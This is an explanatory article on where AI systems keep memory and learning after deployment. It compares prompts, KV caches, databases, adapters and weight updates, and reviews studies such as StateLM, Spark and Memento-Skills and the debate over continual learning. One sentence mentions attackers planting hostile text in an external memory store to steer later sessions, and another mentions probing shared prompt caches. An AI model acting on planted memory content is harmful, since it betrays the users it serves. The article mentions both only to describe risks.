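# Stateful and Stateless AI Systems: Where Memory and Learning Should Live After Deployment

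## What it means for an AI system to keep state

In computing, state is anything a system keeps from earlier inputs that can change how it handles later ones. A pocket calculator with a memory key has state, unlike a printed multiplication table. A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a fixed set of numbers that turns one text into another and keeps nothing afterwards, but the product around it may still greet a user by name and continue last month's project. Researchers and companies disagree about whether a fixed model with notes stored outside it can support lasting memory and learning, or whether the model itself has to change as people use it.

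### The parts of a deployed model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters and written θ, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer sets them through training, which runs the model on a large amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the desired output more likely. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and in ordinary use it does not change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of a user whose praise during a chat has no effect on the model's weights.

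The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account in one call. It includes the input, any reasoning the model generates before it answers, and the reply. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens.

For every token it reads, the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores them so the server doesn't have to compute them again. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example "she sat by the river bank". The cached numbers already encode the link between "river" and "bank", so if a second request continues the sentence, the model only has to process the new words.

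An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, whose own weights stay the same. Developers can train, swap or remove an adapter separately from the model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). External memory consists of files, databases or summaries kept outside the model. Software selects what looks relevant and inserts it into the model's context.

### Stateless calls and stateful systems

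A call to a model is stateless if the distribution of possible outputs depends only on the weights and the input sent with the call:

y ~ p(y | θ, x)

Here x is everything in the request and y is the reply. The definition speaks of a distribution because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same x can produce two different replies without any memory being involved. A stateful system also carries a state s from one exchange to the next:

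y ~ p(y | θ, x, s), followed by s′ = g(s, x, y)

The rule g turns the old state into the new one. It might append the latest message to a file or replace a long history with a summary. It might also run a training step, in which case the weights become part of s and θ is no longer constant.

Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, describes a small open model, Flan-T5, with and without memory. One half of the network encodes the input as a list of vectors, and the other decodes them into a reply. Without memory, the vectors are discarded after each turn. If a user mentions in session one that she likes reading and asks in session three what she likes, she gets no useful answer. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes the same baseline for the decoder-only design that most current chatbots use.

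Most commercial products add state without changing the model, by writing s into x. The software fetches stored text, puts it before the user's new message and sends both to the model as a single input. The product is then stateful, while each call to the model remains stateless. ADK's *State*, a guide to Google's Agent Development Kit, describes a simple case in which a developer writes a placeholder such as {topic} into an instruction and the framework replaces it with the stored value before sending the instruction to the model.

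OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and on the same page recommends the Responses API because it is stateful. Both descriptions are correct, because the model keeps no record between requests but the service does. The service stores each response, for 30 days by default, and can include a chain of earlier responses in the next request, though it bills the customer for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer resends the full conversation with each request. A beta feature can keep the conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, and these work as well as real ones because the model has no separate record to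 compare them with.

The field does not use these terms consistently. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act through tools, classifies agents by whether their behaviour depends on state accumulated before the current prompt or task. By that test, an agent that runs day and night but erases everything between requests is "episodic", while one that runs once a day and acts on its saved notes is always-on. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) applies "stateless" to memory pipelines that index a long conversation once and then answer each question independently from the index, although the definition used here counts the index as state.

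### Four lifetimes

State also differs in how long it lasts and who it applies to. It can serve one reply, one session, one user, or every user of the model. Google's toolkit has a close counterpart to each, which the developer chooses by adding a prefix, or none, to the stored item's name. Items marked "temp:", such as the raw result of a tool call, last for a single invocation. Items with no prefix, such as the current step of a booking, belong to the session. Those marked "user:", such as a preferred language, are kept for one user across sessions, and those marked "app:", such as a discount code, are shared by everyone who uses the application. How long state lasts also depends on where it is stored. With the toolkit's in-memory option, all of it is lost when the program restarts.

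The discount code reaches every user of one application, but it is stored outside the model. A change to the shared weights would reach the users of every application built on the model, and no application developer could inspect the change as a line of text.

Most people use "memory" to mean state that a chatbot keeps for as long as someone uses it. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on the privacy of prompts, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the products that now keep information across sessions, and notes that recent systems increasingly let users export it to a competitor. This is possible because the memory is separate from the provider's model weights.

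### One fact in five places

Suppose a hospital's assistant runs on a language model and must take into account that a patient is allergic to penicillin. That fact could be in five places. The withholding test is a simple way to tell them apart. The tester starts a fresh call, leaves out every stored text that states the fact, and asks which antibiotics the patient should avoid. A cautious model may warn about penicillin allergies anyway, so the tester should compare the answer with one from the same model before it received the fact.

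| Where the fact sits | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How to delete it | Still known when the text is withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whoever sends the request or can see its logs | One call, unless someone resends it | Leave it out of the next request and clear the logs | No |
| KV cache | Nobody, as plain text; requests with the same opening can reuse it | Minutes to hours, sometimes a day | Let it expire | No |
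| Database | Software and staff with access to the record | Until someone deletes it | Delete the record and everything derived from it | No |
| Adapter | Anyone whose requests run with the adapter loaded | Until the operator removes or retrains it | Remove the adapter, or retrain it without the fact | Yes, while loaded, if the training worked |
| Shared weights | Potentially every user of the model | Until later training changes it or the developer retires the model | Retrain, or go back to an earlier copy of the weights | Yes, if the training worked |

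The KV cache is the row most likely to mislead, because the cache is state on the server but the call is still stateless. The cache holds the fact as numbers computed from the patient's record, so it looks like memory inside the model. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the service reuses those numbers only when a new request begins with exactly the same text. If a nurse asks the question without the record, there is no match and the model doesn't have the fact. Including the record lets the service reuse the numbers, which saves time and money but doesn't change the answer.

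Companies keep prompt cache entries for different lengths of time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists a default lifetime of five minutes, with a one-hour option, after which the company deletes the entry. OpenAI promises at least 30 minutes on its current models, sells a 12-hour option, and may keep entries longer than the customer asked for. OpenAI also warns that a person who shares a cache with others could submit guesses and watch for a cache hit, which would confirm that someone had already sent the same text. On current models, a guess must match at least the first 1,024 tokens, so the person would already need to know most of the record. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate key.

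Ding and colleagues point out that in many memory systems, deleting a database row changes the main store but leaves the row's content in summaries and embeddings (numerical representations that the software uses for search). For example, if an earlier step had used the row to write the note "avoid penicillin-class drugs", that note would remain after the deletion.

In a prompt, the surrounding record identifies "this patient", but an example used to train an adapter or the shared weights would have to name the person. Training also spreads the fact over many weights, so there is no single entry to erase afterwards. Removing an adapter does remove the fact, along with everything else that adapter had learned. The shared weights are plainly the wrong place for one person's allergy, and Transformer also reports a risk that new training will overwrite old knowledge. They are the right place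 for the general fact that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Without that knowledge, the assistant could read the allergy note and still recommend amoxicillin.

### "Built in" or "bolted on"

Where an AI system stores its lasting state is a separate question from whether the model was trained to write and use that state. People often combine the two when they ask whether a system's memory is "built in or bolted on."

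With the placeholder in Google's toolkit, the state sits outside the model, and ordinary software does all the reading and writing. The model needs no special training because it receives remembered facts as text. Fine-tuning an adapter on a company's documents puts the state into weights, but the model still hasn't been trained in how to remember. An engineer chooses the documents and decides when to run the fine-tuning.

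Jeong's system combines outside storage with training. It keeps a bank of numbers next to a frozen model, and a small trained adapter lets the model read the bank. After the adapter is trained, no weights change, but the bank keeps filling as conversations proceed. Jeong argues that the training is essential, because the decoder learned to read the current input and adding raw old vectors only dilutes its attention. In the experiment, every system saw only the current turn of a conversation. The scoring guarantees a zero for the model without a bank, so the informative results are those of the six designs with one. All six recalled something with the larger memory, but three collapsed with a memory a tenth of the size. This was a pilot by one author, on one three-billion-parameter model and one dataset, so it shows that the combination is possible but gives little evidence of how well it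 would work at scale. The bank would also pass the withholding test to some degree, with no change to the model's original weights.

Titans, a design Google researchers published in December 2024, keeps state inside the network, which is trained to use it. A small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the larger core model stays frozen.

### From recurrent networks to frozen transformers

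Earlier neural networks for language did carry state forward. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each step. Jeffrey Elman described a simple version in 1990, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, which could retain information over much longer stretches. The weights of these networks also normally stayed fixed in use, and developers usually cleared the hidden state between texts, so the memory was short-lived. Its capacity was limited too, because the hidden state was the same size for a whole book as for a sentence, and reading token by token made training slow.

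In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which dropped the recurrent hidden state. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all the tokens in its window and attends to them directly, and it can process a training text in parallel. But the stored record grows with the text, and the model cannot access anything outside the window.

Two developments in 2020 made frozen weights much more useful. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large model could pick up a task from text in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability now known as in-context learning. Researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches an external store and gives the results to the model. A company could now serve the same weights to all its customers and adapt the model's behaviour through text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues,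 2026) describes the years since as a movement outward from the weights, with developers placing more of a system's capabilities first in the context and then in the software around the model.

Some recent models have brought back recurrent layers, mixing them with attention layers. To resume a paused session, such a model needs both its KV cache and a snapshot of every recurrent layer's state, taken at the same token. This requirement appears in *Hibana* (2026), a system for running agents on devices whose processors share one pool of memory.

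There are four competing views on where lasting memory and learning should live. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that frozen weights with external memory are enough, provided developers keep scaling the systems built around them. Others hold that experience must change the weights, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning (gaining new skills over time without losing old ones) a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence. Titans, a paper from Google researchers, proposes building memory into the architecture, as a part of the network designed to change while the model runs. The fourth view is that deployed weights should stay fixed between releases. One argument for it is the computer scientist Yejin Choi's warning that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning since it passed them.

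## The view that frozen weights with external memory are enough

Proponents think that giving a capable model the right text at the right time is most of what lasting memory requires. Coding agents, ChatGPT and Claude already carry information from one day to the next this way, without changing the model's weights. Whether this is enough depends on how well these methods work now and how much developers can improve them.

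### A coding agent from its first message to its next session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace the date library in a billing program. The agent is a language model that software calls in a loop. At each step the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the software carries it out and returns the result. In her third message, the developer adds a rule that every timestamp must be in UTC, including those in the test files.

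The model keeps nothing between steps, so the software resends the whole transcript each time. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, write this as

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ‖ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the transcript at step t, aₜ is the model's action, oₜ is the result, and ‖ means "followed by". Nothing leaves the transcript. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 200,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together contain about ten million.

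Prompt caching saves some of the repeated computation. With server-side conversation storage, the developer's software sends only the newest message and an identifier, and the provider adds the earlier messages. Neither frees space in the context window, which must still hold the full transcript.

Eventually the transcript no longer fits in the context window. The crudest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest messages and would soon remove the UTC rule. Coding agents commonly use compaction instead, where the software asks the model to summarise the work so far, then starts a new transcript with the summary and perhaps the last few messages. The summary might record that the agent has converted 14 of 20 files, that two tests fail, and that the user prefers UTC. The agent can reopen any file it needs, but the summary has turned a rule that covered the test files into a general preference,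 so the agent may write its next test in local time.

In *Fidelity Before Structure*, Tao An measured this kind of loss in artificial 50-turn conversations. The system summarised the history at turn 40 and kept only the latest five turns word for word. In one of An's examples, a summary reduces an instruction to use type hints everywhere in a program to a preference for type hints. Answers based on summaries matched the planted fact exactly in 14.0% of cases, compared with 91.0% when the system retrieved the original wording. Exact matching penalises correct paraphrases, but the summaries scored only 19.0% on a looser measure. In a separate test, Zahn and Chana found that compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context and dropped rules of behaviour without warning (cited in Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, *Learning on the Job*, 2026).

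A saved note avoids the problem. Before the context window fills, the agent writes "All timestamps in UTC, including test files" to a memory file in the project, where compaction cannot alter it. When the developer opens a new session the next morning, the transcript is empty, but the software puts the memory file at the start of the first request, so the agent follows the rule without anyone repeating it.

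Notes can also hold procedures. If the agent discovers after several failed attempts that the billing tests need a local mail server, it can save the steps as a skill file, with a script that starts the server. It then loads the file in later sessions when needed. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a version sold to businesses, in which the model reads and edits its memory as ordinary files, using the same commands it uses for code. Several agents can share a store, with different permissions for each, and an audit log records activity. Anthropic also reports that its newer models write fuller, better organised notes and are more selective about what they save.

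### Searching old conversations

A week later, the developer may ask why she and the agent rejected a different library. They discussed it in an earlier session, but the agent never wrote down the reason. The software can still retrieve the reason if it kept the transcript.

An's pipeline follows the usual steps. The software splits the transcript into chunks of 512 characters, each overlapping the next by 100. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software embeds it too, looks for the closest chunks, and checks for shared keywords. A second model rescores the best 30 candidates, and the software inserts the top 15 into the prompt with their dates, which takes about 2,100 tokens.

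Many memory products use a model to extract facts, decisions and reminders from a conversation, then store and search these shorter extracts instead of the original text. To test whether the extracts work better than the original text, An changed only what the pipeline stored and kept the models, search method and grading the same.

The system answered more accurately with the original text than with extracts on both public benchmarks. On 699 questions from LoCoMo, a set of ten long machine-generated conversations, it answered 43.9% correctly with verbatim chunks and 28.0% with extracts. On the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, each of which comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat history, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. Most of the gap came from lost detail. When An randomly deleted four-fifths of the tokens in each LoCoMo chunk, accuracy fell to 9.0%. Storing the extracts next to the original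 text made no significant difference to accuracy, so the drop came from discarding the original.

Extracts outscored chunks, 81.0% to about 25%, when An wrote the planted facts to fit the extractor's categories and asked questions that combined several of them. The system with extracts also declined more of the questions that had no answer in the conversation, but still only 15.0% of them, against 6.5% with chunks. Chunks led on questions about facts that had changed over time, but the lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

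The paper has a single author and tests one extraction design, mostly with GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. But the gap was slightly larger when An repeated the LoCoMo test with a Claude model doing both the extraction and the answering. In practice, the coding agent should keep its old transcripts searchable even if it also keeps good notes.

The same experiments help show whether longer context windows could make retrieval unnecessary. LoCoMo conversations are short enough to load in full, and GPT-4o answered 59.9% of the questions correctly that way, well above its score with any form of retrieval. LongMemEval reports that GPT-4o scored 60.6% when it read the longer histories of LongMemEval-S in full. This is below An's 67.4% for retrieved chunks, although the two figures come from different graders. Fitting the text into the window therefore did not guarantee that GPT-4o could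 use it well.

### ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, saved entries only during a conversation and usually only when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* likens it to a person who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. The entries also went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and selects what to remember without being asked. OpenAI concedes that this version was never good enough to work alone, so the process ran alongside the saved list.

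The version OpenAI began to release in June 2026 writes a prose profile of the user instead of depending on that list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The system also revises old entries as time passes. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so a later request for takeaway food gets suggestions near the user's home.

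OpenAI tested three abilities. To test recall, it wrote prompts that the model could answer well only by using a fact from the user's past chats, such as which camera the user owns, and counted a reply as successful if it used the fact correctly. To test whether the model followed preferences, it checked whether replies respected something the user had said before, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. To test freshness, it used prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

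The Decoder reports that recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and freshness rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. OpenAI tested its own product and the tests don't compare ChatGPT with its competitors, but they show a large improvement from better handling of text. The 2026 system still fails about one time in six on recall, one in four on freshness and somewhat more often than that on preferences.

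Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Claude's memory. The older version summarised a user's chats in the background every 24 hours. The new one saves individual topics during the conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published in August 2026, announced that the chatbot and Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, now share this memory. If a user explains in a chat how her team defines its metrics, Cowork can apply the definitions to a slide deck she asks for later.

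Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Cowork can use the shared memory only when it runs in the cloud, and that each project keeps a separate memory. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* adds that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is not included. Claude saves information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects only if the user turns that on, and it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. Subscribers can also have Claude search the original chats by retrieval, which gives them both notes and verbatim text, the combination An recommends.

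The products differ in how much of the memory a user can inspect. Claude's settings list the stored files themselves, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT's settings show a summary of what dreaming has stored, which the user can correct or add to. If a user deletes a Claude chat, the memories Claude made from it remain until she deletes those too. In the older version, deleting a chat also updated the summary.

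### Training a model to manage its own window

In most products, developers decide when to compact a transcript and what to retrieve. Liu and colleagues, at Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, trained models called StateLM to make those decisions themselves.

StateLM has tools for searching a long text, reading part of it, writing notes and deleting earlier messages from its own context. It typically searches for a relevant passage, reads it, writes down the useful facts, and deletes the passage. The rule for updating the transcript becomes

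sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where F can remove material as well as add it. The context therefore grows and shrinks as the model works.

Liu and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.1 work through about 3,300 examples with the same tools. They kept the runs that reached the right answer and had deleted material in time, then trained smaller models to imitate those runs. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some were then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong one −0.5, and a run that broke the format or ran out of space −1.

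On LongMemEval-S, the 14-billion-parameter StateLM answered 64.4% of questions with a window of 32,000 tokens, while the ordinary Qwen3 of the same size answered 54.1% with a window four times as large. This comparison is informative because the average history fit in the ordinary model's window. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, StateLM scored about 52% and the ordinary model about 5%. That gap is larger but less informative, because the source material averaged 552,000 tokens and the ordinary model could hold only 128,000.

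StateLM training mattered a great deal for small models. Without it, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the same tools and detailed written instructions answered at most 30% of the document questions correctly, often because it let its context overflow. Greater size could make up for much of the missing training. An untrained 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the tools scored 67.0% on the chat questions and 55.3% on the research questions, slightly above the best trained 14-billion-parameter model on both, although the larger model also had a larger window. If that pattern holds, good memory management may come with general ability, which would support the view that better frozen models will solve the problem.

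StateLM's keyword search misses passages that express an idea in different words, and the model was relatively weak on questions about user preferences. Each deleted message leaves a short placeholder, and over a long task these placeholders gradually fill the context window too. StateLM shows that a model can learn to control its working context, but its notebook lasts for only one task, so a product would need to save the notes to remember anything in later tasks.

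### Why its supporters would leave the weights alone

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has expressed a view similar to Nathan Lambert's. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and learning within a long context could cover most of what is needed. He regarded training and serving models at longer context lengths as mainly an engineering problem. He also said, though, that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

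A long context window looks promising because it can hold so much. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person some 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A new employee could learn a good deal about a company from 50 hours of reading its documents and correspondence, and the model can consult all of it at once. The window can also hold past cases with their correct answers, because in-context learning works on examples as well as facts.

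The other arguments are practical. Suppose the coding agent wrongly concludes that the billing tests need the live customer database and saves that as a note. The developer can find and correct the note, which she could not do with a mistake trained into the weights. She can also delete a departing client's notes without affecting anyone else's. A better model can use the existing notes as soon as the provider releases it, but an adapter trained for the old model would need retraining. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants.

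Tablan and colleagues add that weight updates require training infrastructure, can erase earlier learning, and need new evaluation and safety checks each time. They argue that many organisations cannot afford this. External memory also has drawbacks, since the model must process the inserted text at every call, and an attacker who gets hostile text into the store can influence later sessions.

The main objection is that looking something up is different from having learned it, and that some skills may need far more experience than a model can absorb from retrieved text. Two studies from 2026 set out to show that a file of lessons makes a frozen model measurably better at its work, a result that would help answer this objection.

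### Learning from feedback without training

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. They used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent starts with no knowledge of the bank's rules and has to find them in about 700 policy documents. Even when the benchmark's creators put the necessary documents straight into the prompt, the best models they tested solved only about 40% of the tasks.

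Every agent in the study could search all the policy documents, and the baseline agent had nothing else. A second agent was also told after each task whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson based on that. A third was given the full list of correct actions as well whenever it failed. Each lesson was a rule that paired a condition with an action, such as "when a customer asks for this kind of card, do that". The agents could save lessons only after a task ended, so that a confident mistake made mid-conversation would not be saved.

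Each agent went through all 97 tasks in four successive rounds. The memory began empty and carried over between rounds. The researchers ran the experiment on Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, and part of it on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. They also froze the notes each model had made from corrections and gave them to the other model.

| Model | Memory in addition to document search | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
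|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from pass/fail verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet 5's finished notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's finished notes | 31.4% | 46 |

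With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as the baseline and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. With pass/fail verdicts alone, it succeeded 1.6 times as often and solved 5 of the 84. The researchers chose those 84 tasks because the baseline had failed them, and a second run of the baseline would probably also have solved a few by chance. With verdicts alone, the number of tasks solved at least once rose only from 13 to 16, and the gain in success per attempt was small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

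The improvement came from the notes. In the first round, before the notes could help with a repeated task, the three Mistral agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By the fourth round, the agent with corrections solved 23, while the baseline had not improved. Sonnet 5 with corrections went from 26 tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth.

It is less clear how much the agents learned beyond the answers to those particular tasks, because the correction contained the right sequence of actions and the agent then attempted the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent never saw the hidden task description, that the simulated customer spoke differently each time, and that the notes also helped a different model. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so a list of answers would have helped it too.

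The first round provides more direct evidence. By its end, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents did no better than the baseline. Lessons from one task apparently helped little with another. Tablan and colleagues note this and suggest that the benchmark's tasks are unusually independent, each depending on its own rule. They also say they did not measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. The experiment therefore supports external memory for recurring situations, which make up much of customer service, but does not show whether it produces broader skill.

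The notes did not always lead to lasting improvement. After solving a task, the Mistral agent with corrections solved it again in the next round only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent that learned from verdicts. Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always right, whereas real customers and reviewers will sometimes be wrong. The larger gains also depended on corrections, which someone has to supply.

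Each model benefited from the other's notes, which supports the argument about portability. Mistral Large solved 23.7% of the tasks in its final round with its own notes, and it did better than that with Sonnet 5's. A company could therefore have an expensive model work out the rules and a cheaper one apply them. Sonnet 5 outperforms Mistral Large by a wide margin but still gained from its notes, because Mistral Large had solved a few tasks that Sonnet 5 had not.

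### Rewriting skills after failures

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on new questions, which gives better evidence of general learning. The system stores skills as folders of written instructions, prompts and code. A separate small model, the router, picks a skill for each task. The large model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, keeps the same weights throughout.

After each attempt, a judge compares the answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the system searches the record of the attempt for the skill most responsible and rewrites that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system replaces it or creates a new one. It also writes a test for each changed skill and restores the old version if the new one fails.

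The mathematics shows how behaviour can change while the model doesn't:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the skills c in M

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s when its library is M. On the right, μ is the probability that the router chooses skill c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading that skill. Training never alters p. The agent's behaviour changes because the library gains better skills and the router chooses among them.

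The researchers compared the full system with a version that could retrieve and use skills but not rewrite them or create replacements for failed ones. They tested both on GAIA, a set of practical questions that need web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in eight subject areas. The agent practised on one set of questions and then answered others it had not seen. On GAIA, the full system scored 66.0% on the new questions and the restricted version scored 52.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%.

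The GAIA result is weak evidence about transfer. The test had only 65 questions, so the gap is about nine questions. *Memento-Skills* also reports that the test questions never triggered most of the skills the agent had improved during practice, because no practice question had been similar enough. The agent had already scored 65.1% on its first attempt at the practice questions, almost the same as its final test score. It reached 91.6% on the practice questions after retries, but it had received feedback on each failure.

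The results on Humanity's Last Exam give stronger support. The agent's final score on 342 test questions was above the 30.8% it achieved on its first pass through the practice set. Its library grew from 5 skills to 235, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. This is real learning outside the weights, at least within a subject. However, the comparison is with a reduced version of the same system, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had been trained on those questions.

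Under certain assumptions, the agent's choice of skills provably approaches the best possible choice. How far its behaviour still falls short of the best possible depends on how often the router picks the wrong skill and how poorly the frozen model adapts a stored skill to a new case. A larger library reduces both errors by making a close match more likely. But when no stored skill is close, the agent depends on what the model could already do.

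### Problems that grow with the store

Finding the right item is already difficult in tests of modest size. In *Memento-Skills*, the trained router chose a suitable skill first 58% of the time, compared with 29% for keyword matching. Two skills can use the same vocabulary but require completely different actions, so similar wording may be a poor guide to what will work.

A wrong note can also be worse than no note. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large with corrections failed three of the 13 tasks that the baseline had solved at least once. They attribute this to chance but accept that a rule general enough to apply to new customers will sometimes apply to the wrong one. They also cite MemCollab, a study in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes included shortcuts that suited only the first model.

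External memory is also hard to revise. AgingBench, another study that Tablan and colleagues cite, found that similar entries can interfere with each other and that correcting one entry may not update others that depend on it. If the billing program's developer later decides to allow local time in test files, the agent has to change its UTC note, any skill file that repeats the rule, and any project summary that mentions it. Spark tries to handle this with automatic processes that merge duplicates, remove old entries and reconcile conflicts. Tablan and colleagues did not test how well those processes cope with unreliable feedback, and their test covered only four rounds of 97 tasks, while a company might keep a memory store for years.

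## The view that experience must change the weights

An agent with good notes can follow a rule it received last week, but the model reading them hasn't changed since the developer released it. Some researchers and commentators want practice to improve the model itself, so that it handles new cases better even when no stored note applies, though few of them would give up the notes.

### An employee who never gets better

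Dwarkesh Patel came to this view by trying to use language models at work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours on small tools to help produce his show. They tidied automatic transcripts, chose clips to post online and drafted essays with him one passage at a time. He rated the models five out of ten on such tasks. He called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" because a model may start out better than the average person but then stays at that level, while his human editors have become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience likes.

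Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argued that no child will learn the instrument from the notes, however good they become.

The comparison fits physical skill, which words capture poorly, better than office work, much of which is already text. Patel accepts that written summaries may serve software engineering well, but he has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it. He has also seen models learn his taste within a session. If he rewrites a bad paragraph and shows the model his version, its next suggestion can be good, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends.

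Developers can train a model further on a particular task with reinforcement learning. Patel objects that somebody has to build a practice environment for each part of the job, which his editors never needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people may learn at work in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought current models differed from people in degree, because they were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples. He also thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. If Greenblatt is right, the podcast example supports changing the weights but does not show that this requires a new discovery. He added that for many tasks, including autonomous programming, models at that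 time failed for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that continual learning was "important and correct". He thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. If it means a system that can already do everything, humans don't qualify, because they start with a foundation of skills and learn most of what they need later. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as an eager, brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. He supports this learning on the job but didn't say whether it should be stored in the weights. Patel added that copies of one model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, which people cannot do.

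### Why a very long context might not be enough

A year after his first essay, Patel set out the best reply to it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast). He notes that people often cite the six months a new employee needs to become productive as proof that learning on the job is necessary. But a large enough context window might hold six months of experience. At 250 words a minute, six months of full-time reading is roughly 20 million tokens, about ten times the largest windows that companies commonly offer. A few more years of progress could close that gap.

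Patel questions how much of a job a model can practise before starting it. AI companies train models on huge numbers of tasks that software can check, hoping the models will develop general problem-solving ability. He argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that resets exactly. Coding meets this condition. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but placing one isn't grindable because Amazon would detect and block the bots. Companies can build imitation websites for practice, but this takes a lot of human labour. If many jobs are this hard to simulate, a model will have to learn much of the work by doing it.

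Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his colleague Khurram Javed argue more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. External memory can correct a fact, for example with a note that a deadline has changed, but it is unclear whether it can also correct a way of thinking.

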